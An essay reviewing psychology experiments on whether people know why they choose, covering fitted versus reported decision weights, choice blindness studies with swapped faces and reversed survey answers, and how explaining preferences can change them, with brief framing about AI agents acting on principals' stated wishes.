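A person's reported weights can correlate at 0.8 or 0.9 with the weights fitted to their choices and still not lead to those choices. Suppose a tenant reports weights of 0.6 for size, 0.3 for kitchen and 0.1 for quiet, while the weights fitted to the tenant's choices are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The two sets correlate at about 0.92, higher than the average in any of the three experiments.

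Home X scores 0.9 for size and 0 for the other two. Home Y scores 0 for size and 1 for each of the others.

| | Home X | Home Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reported weights | 0.6 × 0.9 = **0.54** | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.40 |
| Fitted weights | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.4 + 0.1 = **0.50** |

An agent that followed the tenant's report would rent X, though the tenant would choose Y more often than not. The mistake is small here, because the fitted weights favour Y by only 0.05, but it can be larger. If X scores 0.67 for size, the reported weights still narrowly favour X, by 0.402 to 0.400, while the fitted weights favour Y by 0.500 to 0.335.

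These disagreements are uncommon among homes in general. If scores varied independently and at random, the two sets of weights would disagree about roughly one pair in fifteen. They can disagree only when each home is better in some respect, because any positive weights favour a home that is better in every respect. But people are most likely to want help with these choices, because neither home is clearly better.

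John and Edwards also observed that when options that are good in one respect tend to be good in others, almost any weights produce much the same ranking, so a test of self-knowledge can't distinguish accurate reports from inaccurate ones. In their second experiment, they gave four students diamonds whose qualities tended to conflict, and the students' reported weights generally matched the true formula less well. But two of the four never learned the prices well, so this comparison is inconclusive.

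Even a perfect correlation would not show that reported weights match fitted ones, because correlation ignores any constant added to all the weights. Fitted weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 correlate perfectly with the tenant's reported ones, but they favour Y by 1.00 to 0.81. Morris and colleagues also measured the average difference between reported and fitted weights, which would reveal such a gap. On a scale from −1 to 1, it was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films. The tenant's average difference in the first example is about 0.07, so the typical participant's reported weights were further from the fitted ones.

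### Choosers and paid observers

An accurate report could still come from self-inference. To test how accurate such inference could be, the researchers paired each of several hundred new participants with a person from the first home experiment or the film experiment. These observers saw each pair of options for seven seconds, learned which one the other person had chosen, and clicked on it themselves. They then answered the same questions about the other person's weights and method. Unlike the original choosers, they were offered a bonus for accuracy.

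The choosers still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Choosers were also between 24% and 35% more likely to name the whole method correctly, although the statistical evidence for this advantage is weaker. For homes, observers identified strangers' weights better than the decision scientists had expected people to identify their own. Other people can evidently infer from someone's choices much, but not all, of what that person can say about their criteria.

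The source of the rest is less clear. Morris and colleagues looked for signs that the choosers had relied on private theories about themselves. If such theories came from a person's background, observers of a similar background should have been more accurate, but they weren't. People with more experience of choosing homes or films should also have had better theories, but they reported their weights no more accurately.

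This makes some versions of the idea less likely, but two people of the same age and sex can easily hold different theories about themselves. Another possibility is that a participant decides after a few pairs to go by size, sticks to that decision, and remembers it at the end. The observer never hears the decision and has to reconstruct it. Whether remembering it counts as introspection depends on how strictly we use the word, but it is a much more modest ability than watching oneself weigh nine attributes at once. It would be easiest for people who used only one attribute.

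Morris and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out such explanations. They propose a better test using subtle visual cues, which are known to change how people weigh attributes. If people could report such a change in their own weights, their success would be hard to attribute to a theory they already held.

### Differences between people, and between tasks

Accuracy varied widely, from almost perfect in some participants to worse than chance in others. The researchers checked whether this was because some methods of choosing are easier to describe, because the models fitted some people badly, or because some people misunderstood the questions. Together, these explained at most about a quarter of the variation. The researchers also tested participants' attention, reasoning ability and experience, and used questionnaires to ask how much they reflect on themselves and how well they feel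 they understand themselves. None of these reliably predicted accuracy, so a person's feeling that they have insight into their choices is not evidence that they do.

Some of the variation is bound to be noise, since a correlation across nine attributes is a rough measure of one person's self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest repeating the test to find out how much. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) gave 239 people a similar test of their own design twice, a day or two apart. They found its measures reliable, which suggests that at least some of the difference between people is real. In another of their experiments, people who knew their weights better by some of the measures were happier with their choices.

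Cash and Oppenheimer's test is also much shorter, with 14 choices among three homes, each described by six attributes. They argue that making a hundred or more choices tires people and pushes them towards using a single attribute, which may not be how they would normally choose. If so, the task may partly explain why such a high proportion of people did this in the home experiments. Morris and colleagues reply that a long series of minor decisions could just as easily make people choose out of habit and pay less attention to how they are choosing. They also point out that people who used more complicated methods still reported their weights well.

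Two other features of the task probably made it easier. The instructions told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were making their choices, and each choice came with a table of the same nine attributes that participants later reported on. Someone looking round a real flat has no such table, and may be swayed by the smell of the stairwell or the manner of the agent. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of what influences them without such a table, and that they may weigh the attributes differently when they are actually looking for somewhere to live.

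## People defending choices they did not make

Participants in the home and film experiments could be wrong about why they had picked an option, but nobody doubted that they knew which one they had picked. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this assumption in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* by handing people the option they had turned down and asking why they had chosen it.

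Unlike the stocking study, this method also lets researchers tell which individuals are wrong. If a man points to a photograph of a blonde woman and then says he picked her for her dark hair, his explanation is wrong regardless of what other participants chose.

### The card trick

The experimenter held up two cards, each with a black-and-white photograph of a woman's face, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. He then laid both cards face down and slid the chosen one across the table. In some rounds he asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice.

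In three of the fifteen rounds, the participant got the wrong card. The experimenter had hidden a second card, showing the other woman, behind each visible one. When he lowered the cards, he slid the hidden one across and covered the original with his sleeve. The participant lost sight of the face for about two seconds.

The team tried this on 120 people and left out two who had seen through a badly performed trick. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others had as long as they liked. The swapped faces looked fairly similar for some participants and not very similar for others.

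Participants reported only 46 of the 354 swaps at once, or 13%, even though the researchers counted any sign that something had gone wrong with the choice as a report. The similarity of the faces made no difference overall. Unlimited time helped somewhat, but even people who had unlimited time and dissimilar faces reported no more than 27% of the swaps.

The researchers then asked everyone what they had thought of the experiment, whether they had found anything odd, and whether they had noticed anything strange about the pictures. After explaining the trick, they let anyone who claimed to have noticed it look through the pictures and point out the swapped ones. Counting all of these later reports, even from people who also pointed to the wrong pictures, brought the total to at most 26%. The opening questions about anything odd added only one swap. The number of swaps people seem to notice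 therefore depends a good deal on how persistently researchers ask.

Before revealing the trick, the researchers also asked participants whether they would notice such swaps in a hypothetical experiment. Of those who had noticed none, 84% said they would. Many were surprised to learn the truth, and some could hardly believe it.

The effect also occurs without sleight of hand. In three earlier experiments, the same team made the swap on a computer screen, and participants detected between 19% and 37% of the swaps. In one experiment, an eye-tracker confirmed that people looked at the pictures both before and after choosing.

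### Reasons for the wrong face

People had explained three real choices and three swapped ones, so the researchers could compare the two sets of reasons. Three raters scored the reasons without knowing which were which, and found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain they were. People explaining a swapped choice were no more likely to laugh nervously or to have no reason at all. They questioned their own motives more often, but in only 5% of their explanations of swapped choices.

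The similarity is less striking because the explanations were short. They averaged under 40 characters, about the length of "She has nice eyes and a friendly smile", which leaves little room for signs of invention.

The content of the explanations is more informative. Some people cited a feature that only the woman on the wrong card had, like the dark hair in the example above, which can't have been why they chose the other woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. They evidently remembered something about the face they had chosen without realising they were looking at a different one. Many explanations, such as "she has a nice face", could apply to either woman. The researchers thought these were probably made up too, but a person who liked both faces for the same reason could have been telling the truth.

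Johansson and colleagues also raised the more radical possibility that if people explain choices they never made as easily as real ones, they may make up their reasons for real choices too. The experiment can't settle this, because an invented reason and a remembered one both fit the picture when someone is holding the card they chose, and the raters had no way to tell them apart.

### Reversed moral opinions

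A preference between two strangers' faces may not matter enough to remember. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with 12 statements. About half rated general principles, such as that protecting citizens' personal integrity is more important than promoting their welfare. The rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

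On the first page of a questionnaire attached to a clipboard, a slip of paper printed with statements was lightly glued over another set, some of which said the opposite. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off. When they turned back, their ratings were the same, but some of the statements had been reversed. Someone who had given an 8 to banning surveillance now seemed to have given an 8 to permitting it. The experimenter asked participants to read out three statements, two of them reversed, and to explain their ratings. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter also summed up each position, asking "so you do agree that…?"

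Participants corrected about a third of the reversed principles and almost half of the reversed issues on the spot. The totals were 44% and 50% when reversals they later claimed to have noticed were included. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Almost nobody suspected the questionnaire, and those who objected said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

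Participants who accepted a reversal usually defended it. The researchers removed any mention of how each person had answered from the transcripts, then had three raters judge where each speaker stood on the nine-point scale. For accepted reversals, the raters' judgments correlated at 0.71 with the reversed opinion. For ordinary answers, they correlated at 0.59 with the participant's actual rating. At least once, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view clearly enough for all three raters to agree.

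This also makes it unlikely that most of them had misread "permitted" as "forbidden" in the new statement, because anyone who did would have gone on defending their original view.

People accepted reversals of strong opinions as well as lukewarm ones. The average accepted reversal moved a person's rating 4.4 points along the scale. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to object, but even those who had chosen 1 or 9 missed 31% of the reversals. People who said they held strong moral views in general were no better at noticing reversals than others. Politically active people seemed to notice more reversals on issues in the news, but not on abstract principles.

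Hall and colleagues suggested that people may be more open to other positions than their ratings imply. They were reluctant to conclude that half the Swedish population has no real opinions on current moral issues, or that ordinary survey scales are meaningless. They also suspected that some of the new opinions would have lasted if nobody had explained the trick. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) later reported lasting changes.

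### Remembering the choice before seeing the card

In both experiments, people gave their reasons with the false evidence in front of them. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with 30 students, but for one of the three swaps they kept the card face down while an interviewer guided the student back through the choice for 17 to 45 minutes.

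The interviewer asked the student to imagine hearing the question again and seeing the two pictures, and then to say what they had looked at first and what had happened next. The interviewer repeatedly asked "how" but never "why", because the researchers believe asking "why" leads people to justify a choice instead of describing it. The student turned over the card only at the end.

Students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview, compared with 33% after the usual question, including swaps they reported only at the end of the experiment. Immediate detections rose from 10% to 32% with the interview. The card had been out of sight for at least 17 minutes instead of two seconds, so forgetting should have made the swap harder to notice.

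The experiment was small, with only about 25 interviews before a swap. The interviewer also knew which cards were wrong. The researchers checked the recordings to make sure nobody had described the chosen face to a student, but a long interview about a single card may itself have suggested that the card was special. By the end, students had also described the face in detail and could compare their description with the card.

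Still, the increase is large and suggests that many people who accept the wrong card could remember the right one if they tried. Petitmengin and colleagues think that in the usual procedure people don't try. They look at the card in their hand and comment on what they see. One student who was holding the wrong card said she had been drawn to the woman's eyes, which were clearer than the other woman's. She then said perhaps they weren't clearer, and settled on "nicer".

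The researchers also conclude that the students' long descriptions of how they had chosen were reliable, but this doesn't follow. A student who remembers a brunette with large eyes can tell that the card shows somebody else, even if they don't accurately remember how they compared the two faces.

### Noticing without saying so

If people can remember what they chose, some may notice the swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue that this covert detection is common and that earlier researchers mistook it for blindness.

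The researchers ran two experiments on a computer. In one, 41 people saw pairs of colour photographs and guessed which had scored higher in a photography contest. In the other, 23 people chose the more attractive of two women's faces, as in the original study. In eight of the 30 rounds in each experiment, the computer swapped the chosen picture for the other one. The supposedly chosen picture stayed on the screen for five seconds while an eye-tracker measured participants' pupils, and then they gave their reasons. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick, showed participants all the pairs and asked them to mark the ones that had been swapped.

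| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that people reported at once | 56% | 60% |
| Reported swaps that they identified again afterwards | 86% | 53% |
| Unreported swaps that they identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Other rounds that they wrongly marked as swaps | 3% | 9% |

The photograph results are strong evidence that people had noticed far more than they said. Only 10 of the 41 participants reported the first swap when it happened, but 31 identified it afterwards.

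The results for faces are harder to interpret because people had trouble remembering the faces. They later failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had pointed out during the experiment, so the 29% of unreported swaps they identified is not as low as it first seems. Suppose that people later identify a swap they noticed silently as often as one they reported, and a swap they missed no more often than they wrongly mark an ordinary round. They would then have identified 53% of the unreported swaps if they had noticed them all, and 9% if they had noticed none. The actual figure is a little under halfway between, which would mean that they noticed about 47% of the unreported swaps. The same calculation for photographs gives 96%.

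These estimates may be too high, because people marked the pairs after learning about the trick. Someone who remembered explaining why they chose a picture of a harbour, but knew they would never have picked it over a forest, could work out that the pictures had been swapped even if they hadn't noticed at the time.

This is less of a problem for the photographs, because before revealing anything, the researchers also asked the more general question of whether people had noticed anything special about the experiment. 30 of the 41 mentioned that some of their choices had changed. In the face experiment, 11 of the 20 people who answered mentioned this. After the researchers explained the trick, all 22 who answered said they had noticed. Some may have thought earlier that it wasn't worth mentioning, but others may have been claiming more than they had noticed.

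Grassi and colleagues also combine the two experiments and estimate that 65.5% of all unreported swaps were covert detections. But about two thirds of the unreported swaps came from the photograph experiment, so this average is weak evidence of how often people covertly detected swapped faces, which the original study used.

### What the pupils add

Pupils tend to widen when people are surprised. In both experiments, pupils widened more after a swap than in an ordinary round, even when people did not mention the swap. The researchers could use pupil size to tell swaps from ordinary rounds about 65% of the time for photographs and 61% for faces. They could not use it to predict whether someone would report a swap.

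This suggests that people's reactions differed less than what they said, but it doesn't prove that people who didn't report the swap were aware of it. Pupils also widen with mental effort. Another team had found the same widening on unreported swaps, and thought people were working harder without knowing that anything was wrong. Grassi and colleagues reject this explanation mainly because so many of their participants later said they had noticed. The argument is reasonable for photographs, but weaker for the faces that people neither reported nor identified later. Pupils widened on those too, and the measurement can't show whether people had noticed the swap and forgotten it or had never been aware of it.

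The samples were also small. For photographs, the researchers had usable pupil recordings from 11 participants, covering only 16 swaps that people neither reported nor identified. Pupils did not widen reliably during these swaps, but with so few recordings the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

### Why people keep quiet

Ten people never mentioned a swap during the photograph experiment. Nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People who reported only some of the swaps usually said they had kept quiet about the others because they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

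These explanations occur to people more naturally in computer experiments than in card experiments. Someone who has pointed at a face and watched the experimenter slide the card across the table can't think they pressed the wrong key. They must either distrust their memory or suspect the experimenter of cheating. Grassi and colleagues accept that people in the card experiments may stay silent for different reasons, but see no reason why people would notice the switch without saying so only on computers.

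The main evidence against this is how people reacted when they learned the truth. Hall and colleagues thought it very unlikely that participants had noticed the reversals, kept quiet, and then pretended to be surprised and curious when the researchers explained. The researchers had also made it easy to object, since participants could say they had misread the questionnaire. Some participants in the original card experiment may still have noticed the switch without being detected, because that experiment used the same kind of unfamiliar black-and-white faces that Grassi's participants found hard to identify afterwards.

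Probably some participants who say nothing about the switch have noticed it and others have not, in proportions that vary with the material and the procedure. When distinctive photographs are shown on a screen, most of those who say nothing seem to have noticed. Nobody has a good estimate for unfamiliar faces shown on cards.

### Trusting the experimenter

In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested whether people report more swaps when they have less reason to trust the experimenters. They had 77 students choose between faces on a computer and give their reasons by clicking buttons, one of which read "I chose the other card".

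Between the first swap and the second, some of the students saw a fake Windows error message and went to get help. An actor playing the experimenter either fixed the problem confidently or admitted that he didn't really know how. A control group saw no error message. On the second swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent experimenter clicked the button, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of the control group. On the first swap, the three groups had clicked it at about the same rate.

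By the last swap, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The same happened in two further experiments. In one, an actor in the waiting room posed as another participant and praised or criticized the laboratory. Of the people who had heard the criticism, 25% reported the first swap, compared with none of those who had heard the praise, but by the third swap the two groups' reporting rates were nearly equal. In an online experiment with 442 people, a welcome message that made the team seem inexperienced had a smaller effect, which also faded. Even with the least trusted experimenters, no more than half of participants ever reported a swap.

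The rise from 11% to 44% can hardly come from better memory for faces, since the actor did nothing to improve it. At least some of the students who trusted the experimenter must have had enough information to object but not used it. The researchers can't tell whether those students noticed the swap and politely said nothing, or sensed that something was wrong and assumed the mistake was theirs. In the waiting-room and online experiments, people with a low opinion of the team were also slightly more likely to report a swap that hadn't happened. This suggests that distrust made people more willing to object, whether or not it also made them better at noticing swaps.

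### Swaps that people know to expect

Johansson and colleagues had predicted that most people would spot the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. Vogel, Johansson and Hall (2022) tested this online in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*. They told people to look out for false feedback, but people still accepted as their own some options they hadn't chosen. Whether people noticed a swap depended on how easy the options were to tell apart and how likely they thought a swap was.

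Politeness doesn't easily explain this. People asked to report swaps have no social reason to ignore one, and they can't assume that a wrong picture is just part of the experiment. At least some of those who don't report a swap must therefore have failed to recognise it.

Vogel and colleagues explain the result with a preliminary Bayesian model, in which people combine what they already believed with new evidence and give each more weight the more reliable they think it is. Here the new evidence is a sense that the face is wrong, and the prior belief is that experimenters hand people the card they pointed to. If that belief is strong enough, it outweighs the evidence and the person accepts the card.

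The rule for combining them is

odds of a swap = odds beforehand × (chance of the feeling after a swap ÷ chance of the feeling without one).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a face feels wrong after 90% of swaps and, because memory is imperfect, in 5% of ordinary rounds. The feeling is then 18 times as likely after a swap. With similar faces, it might occur after 60% of swaps and in 30% of ordinary rounds, making it only twice as likely after a swap. The same feeling would then be weaker evidence that a swap had occurred.

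| What the person believes | Chance of a swap beforehand | How telling the feeling is | Chance of a swap, given the feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter is reliable | 1 in 1,000 | 18 times | 2% |
| The experimenter makes mistakes | 1 in 20 | 18 times | 49% |
| One card in five is wrong | 1 in 5 | 18 times | 82% |
| One card in five is wrong, but the faces are similar | 1 in 5 | 2 times | 33% |

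In the first row, the person would be right to blame their memory, given what they know. In the last row, they have been warned about swaps but still have good reason to accept the card.

On this account, people can sense that something is wrong but reasonably conclude that nothing is, which puts them somewhere between blindness and covert detection. In his doctoral thesis, Vogel similarly attributes choice blindness to an interaction between an automatic system that monitors outcomes and reasoning about those outcomes.

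The account also allows for the opposite mistake, in which people disown a choice that is theirs. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people very confidently rejected the outcome they wanted if they had reached it by the wrong movement. They seem to have treated the movement as better evidence of what they had chosen than the face itself.

The model's flexibility is also a weakness, because it can fit almost any detection rate if a researcher decides afterwards how strongly people expected a swap. Marchant and colleagues favour a similar explanation, but they didn't measure these expectations and can't rule out that their actor just made complaining less awkward. One of their results is also hard for the model to explain. People who have just caught one swap should expect more, yet among students who had met the incompetent experimenter, the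 detection rate fell from 44% on the second swap to 30% on the third. The researchers suggest that these students may have lost interest.

### Knowing what one chose

These experiments do not show that people are generally ignorant of what they have just chosen. People accept swaps most often when the choices are between unfamiliar faces, which are hard to remember, and when the choices have no consequences. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate and caught about 85% of the swaps. Nobody has shown that people would miss a swap in a major choice, such as which house to buy.

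The experiments do show that people can give up a correct belief about their choice when an apparently reliable record contradicts it. The experimenters falsify the equivalent of the Lisbon traveller's booking record. Most records are accurate, so a traveller who remembers choosing the noon flight but has a confirmation for the 6 a.m. one may sensibly conclude that they clicked on the wrong line. If the confirmation were false, they would be mistaken about what they chose, but only because they trusted a kind of evidence that is usually reliable.

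People who think they pressed the wrong key know more about their own choice than people who defend one they did not make. They still know which picture they preferred and are mistaken only about which key they pressed. An experimenter who relies on immediate reports would count them as blind to their own choice, which would make people's self-knowledge look worse than it is.

Another possibility is that some people change their minds. When Grassi's participants had been unsure of their choice, they were less likely to report a swap during the experiment, and some described the decision as a toss-up. Someone who sees the other picture, finds it just as good and accepts it may be right about what they prefer now, even if they wrongly think they preferred it all along.

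### What the reasons are worth

If people noticed a swap but didn't mention it, that does much less to restore confidence in the reasons they gave. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never mentioned a swap, eight said they had given reasons for the picture they hadn't chosen. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two swaps, said "Huh? I did not choose that", and then explained the choice anyway.

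If these people knew that the picture wasn't the one they had chosen, they weren't confabulating. Like Swati in Bortolotti's example, they were giving a good reason instead of their actual one. People who are playing along don't believe their explanation, unlike people who have been fooled by the swap, but a listener may have no way to tell the difference. Neither kind of explanation reveals why the person made their original choice.

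People's explanations of their real choices can still be accurate. People's reports about choosing homes often were, but Morris and colleagues could tell this only by comparing the reports with the choices. The card experiments suggest that a listener can't tell a true explanation from a made-up one by how confident, detailed or heartfelt it sounds, since raters who judged explanations this way found no difference between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones.

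Whether people give their reasons before or after seeing the option may matter more. Someone holding a photograph can find something to like in it. Petitmengin's students had to describe their choice while the card was face down, so they could not invent reasons by looking at the wrong face. Their descriptions could still have been inaccurate.

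## Preferences that change when people explain them

Someone who finds reasons to like the face on the wrong card may end up liking it. Explaining a preference can change it even without trickery, which is a problem for anyone who checks an AI's actions against what its principal says. Suppose the Lisbon traveller is leaning towards the noon flight when the agent asks them to explain what they want. Price is easier to put into words than a vague dread of early mornings, so the traveller talks about price, decides that the €60 flight is better, and sincerely says so. The agent books it. An auditor would find that the booking matches what the traveller said, but the agent's question helped produce the preference they stated, and they may no longer hold it when the alarm goes off at three in the morning.

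### Jams and posters

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate five strawberry jams that experts had also rated. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The students who wrote about their major agreed fairly well with the experts, with a correlation of 0.55, but the correlation was only 0.11 for those who had explained their tastes, according to Newell and Shanks in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from their book in The MIT Press Reader.

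In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's. Wilson and Schooler thought giving reasons drew people's attention to the wrong criteria, while evaluating many attributes made the options seem more alike.

Newell and Shanks doubt that the jam study shows that thinking too much is harmful. The students' ratings closely followed the reasons they had just written, perhaps because they wanted to look consistent. Most of them had also tasted all five jams before explaining any, so they may have been describing fading memories. In an early version of the study, five people gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to be conclusive. A related claim is that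 people make better complex choices after a distraction than after careful thought, but distraction made no difference in a later experiment with almost 400 people.

Another, simpler objection, which Wilson came to share, is that students who disagree with the experts about jam haven't made a mistake if they enjoy the jam they prefer. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) therefore looked at whether people stayed happy with what they chose. They showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, including a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. After the students rated the posters, the experimenter offered each student one to take home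 and left the room while she picked it.

Twenty of the 21 students in the control group took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. Those 22 had thought of about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, apparently because it is easier to say what is good about a humorous poster than about a Monet. Their ratings followed their reasons.

About 25 days later, another experimenter phoned the students and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up, and meant to keep it. She also asked how much they liked it and how much money they would want for it. Students who had given reasons were less satisfied, by about half a standard deviation on average, even though they had initially rated the poster they took at least as highly as the control group had rated theirs.

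Wilson and colleagues suggest that the reasons faded and the students' usual tastes returned. That would explain why the least satisfied students were those who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster, but the researchers reached only six of them. The 14 who had given reasons and taken a painting anyway were also less satisfied than control students with paintings. The explanation doesn't predict this difference, unless some of the 14 had switched between the two paintings. With groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

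The effect may depend on the kind of question people are asked. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who focused on how they felt, without trying to explain it, did not change their attitudes in this way.

### Choosing the same face again

The students with the posters knew what they had chosen. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) used the card trick to test how people's preferences change when they are wrong about what they chose. Forty people chose one face from each of 15 pairs. For six pairs, they explained their choice and rated both faces, but in three of those six the experimenter had handed them the face they had not chosen. They then chose from all 15 pairs again, with no swaps.

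People chose the same face again in 93% of the ordinary pairs but only 57% of the swapped ones. When they had not reported the swap, the figure was 44%, so more often than not they chose the face they had originally rejected, though some may have noticed the swap silently and played along. At the end, they rated each face separately on a ten-point scale. They rated the face they had first chosen 1.2 points above the other in ordinary pairs and 0.2 points above it in swapped pairs.

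People also tend to like things more after looking at them for longer. To test whether this explained the effect, the researchers had another 20 people spend ten seconds looking at the face they had rejected, without presenting it as their choice. These participants repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for a group who experienced swaps. The difference was barely statistically significant, so longer exposure may still account for part of the effect.

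All of this happened within one session. Another team found a similar change in people's preferences for faces, but Strandberg and colleagues report that the change had disappeared a week later.

### Voters with altered answers

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar experiment on voters near the end of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. People marked how they intended to vote on a 100 mm line running from the left-wing coalition to the right-wing one. They then rated 12 policies on which the coalitions disagreed, such as raising petrol taxes. For 113 people, the experimenter secretly replaced about seven answers, asked them to explain several of the new answers, and then added up the answers with them to see which coalition they agreed with. In 92% of cases, the total contradicted the person's original voting intention or,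 if they were undecided, their original answers, and all of these people accepted the total as their own.

When they marked the line again, their marks had moved an average of 16 mm towards the false result. In a control group of 47, whose answers nobody had altered, the marks moved 2 mm.

The article's best-known figure, that 48% of these voters were willing to consider changing sides, is generous because it includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, and 6% who started undecided and made up their minds. Only 29% gave up a definite intention; 10% switched coalitions and 19% became undecided. The experimenters revealed the trick straight afterwards, so nobody knows how long these changes would have lasted.

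The effect on voting did not appear in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the procedure with 56 people in Buenos Aires before the 2015 presidential run-off. People failed to notice 60% of the altered answers they were asked to explain, but nobody who had supported a candidate changed their mind. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The online test was weaker because answers were moved only slightly past the midpoint and people were simply told that their opinions were closer to the other candidate's.

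The street experiment was small, but it is harder to dismiss. Some participants said they felt too strongly to vote for the other side, or that the questions had missed what they cared about. Their objections may have been reasonable. Sweden's coalitions had published opposing positions on every issue in the questionnaire, while Argentina's candidates had no detailed programmes and both of its traditional parties had left-wing and right-wing factions. An Argentine voter therefore had more reason than a Swedish one to ignore the total. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) reports that false feedback made Americans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least momentarily.

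### A week later

Strandberg and colleagues measured how long such changes last. In two experiments, 140 and 232 participants rated 12 political proposals on a tablet and then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The tablet had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read out each answer and said what it meant, while the other half also gave reasons for it. Everyone rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later, and again after about a week.

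People accepted about half the false answers. The table shows how far their later ratings had moved towards the false side on a 100-point scale. The figures are calculated from the researchers' combined estimates for both experiments.

| False answers that people accepted | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Only read out | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Also explained | 30.3 | 20.2 |

After a week, people were still on the opposite side from their original answer in 41% of these cases in the first experiment and 47% in the second. For answers that the tablet had not changed, the figures were 12% and 17%.

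Explaining a false answer seems to strengthen its effect, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. People who had to explain their answers corrected about 55% of the false ones, compared with about 45% for people who did not. The false answers they still accepted may therefore have concerned opinions they held more loosely, which would exaggerate the effect of explaining. When the researchers counted every altered answer, whether or not people had corrected it, explaining added only about three points, and the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment. The second experiment also timed the explanations. When people accepted a false answer, how long they talked made no clear difference to their later ratings. When they corrected one, the longer they had spent on it, the further their ratings still shifted towards it.

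The evidence that false answers changed later ones is stronger, because the tablet picked at random which answers to alter. Across all the altered answers, people's ratings moved about 12 points further than for unaltered answers within minutes, and about 5 to 7 points further after a week. Some people may have repeated what they remembered last putting down, especially as they had answered on paper in between, but they would still have been treating the false answer as their own.

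### Constructed preferences and noisy reports

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference when asked for it, instead of retrieving one they already hold. This is known as preference construction. Part of the evidence comes from studies of bets. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. Their choice and their prices can't both reflect the same preference.

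The rival view is that people have stable preferences but report them imprecisely, so that

reported preference = true preference + random error.

This kind of error can look like a change in preference. Psychologists had long found that after people choose between two paintings they rated similarly, they rate the chosen one higher and the other lower. As Johansson and colleagues describe, Chen and Risen found the same pattern in 2010 when people rated the paintings twice before choosing, so the choice could not have affected the ratings. Suppose someone's true liking is 7 for one painting and 5 for the other, but error puts both at 6 the first time. The second ratings will probably be closer to 7 and 5, and the person will probably choose the painting they like more. Choosing then seems to have changed the ratings, even though the person's taste stayed the same.

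Random error can't explain the results for swapped faces in the same way. The experimenters chose at random which pairs to swap, so error alone should have led people to repeat about as many of their choices in swapped pairs as in ordinary ones. They repeated far fewer. But this doesn't show that people had no preference to begin with, since they may have had one that the swap changed, or formed one when they first saw the pair and remembered it a few minutes later.

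Repeated measurement could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could ask people about the same preference several times over some weeks, have a randomly chosen half explain it partway through, and then keep asking. If people only report a stable preference with noise, both groups' answers should scatter around the same average throughout, and averaging a person's answers should give a better estimate of what they want. If explaining temporarily displaces a stable preference, the average answer among those who explained should shift and then return. If explaining creates a new preference, their average should shift and not return.

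The existing studies are rough versions of this test. People's regret over the posters suggests that they returned to an older preference. The political attitudes had partly reverted after a week, and nobody knows whether they would have reverted further.

Even perfectly consistent answers would not prove that people had a preference before they were asked, because the first question may have created the one they kept repeating. Researchers could check this by asking some people only at the end. If answering earlier had helped the others form a preference, the people asked only at the end should be easier to sway, for example by changing the order of the options.

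Both accounts can also be true of the same person. Johansson and colleagues point out that someone who slightly prefers A may choose B through random error, notice that they chose B, and infer that they like B, so that they prefer B the next time they report a preference.

### Preferences that are harder to change

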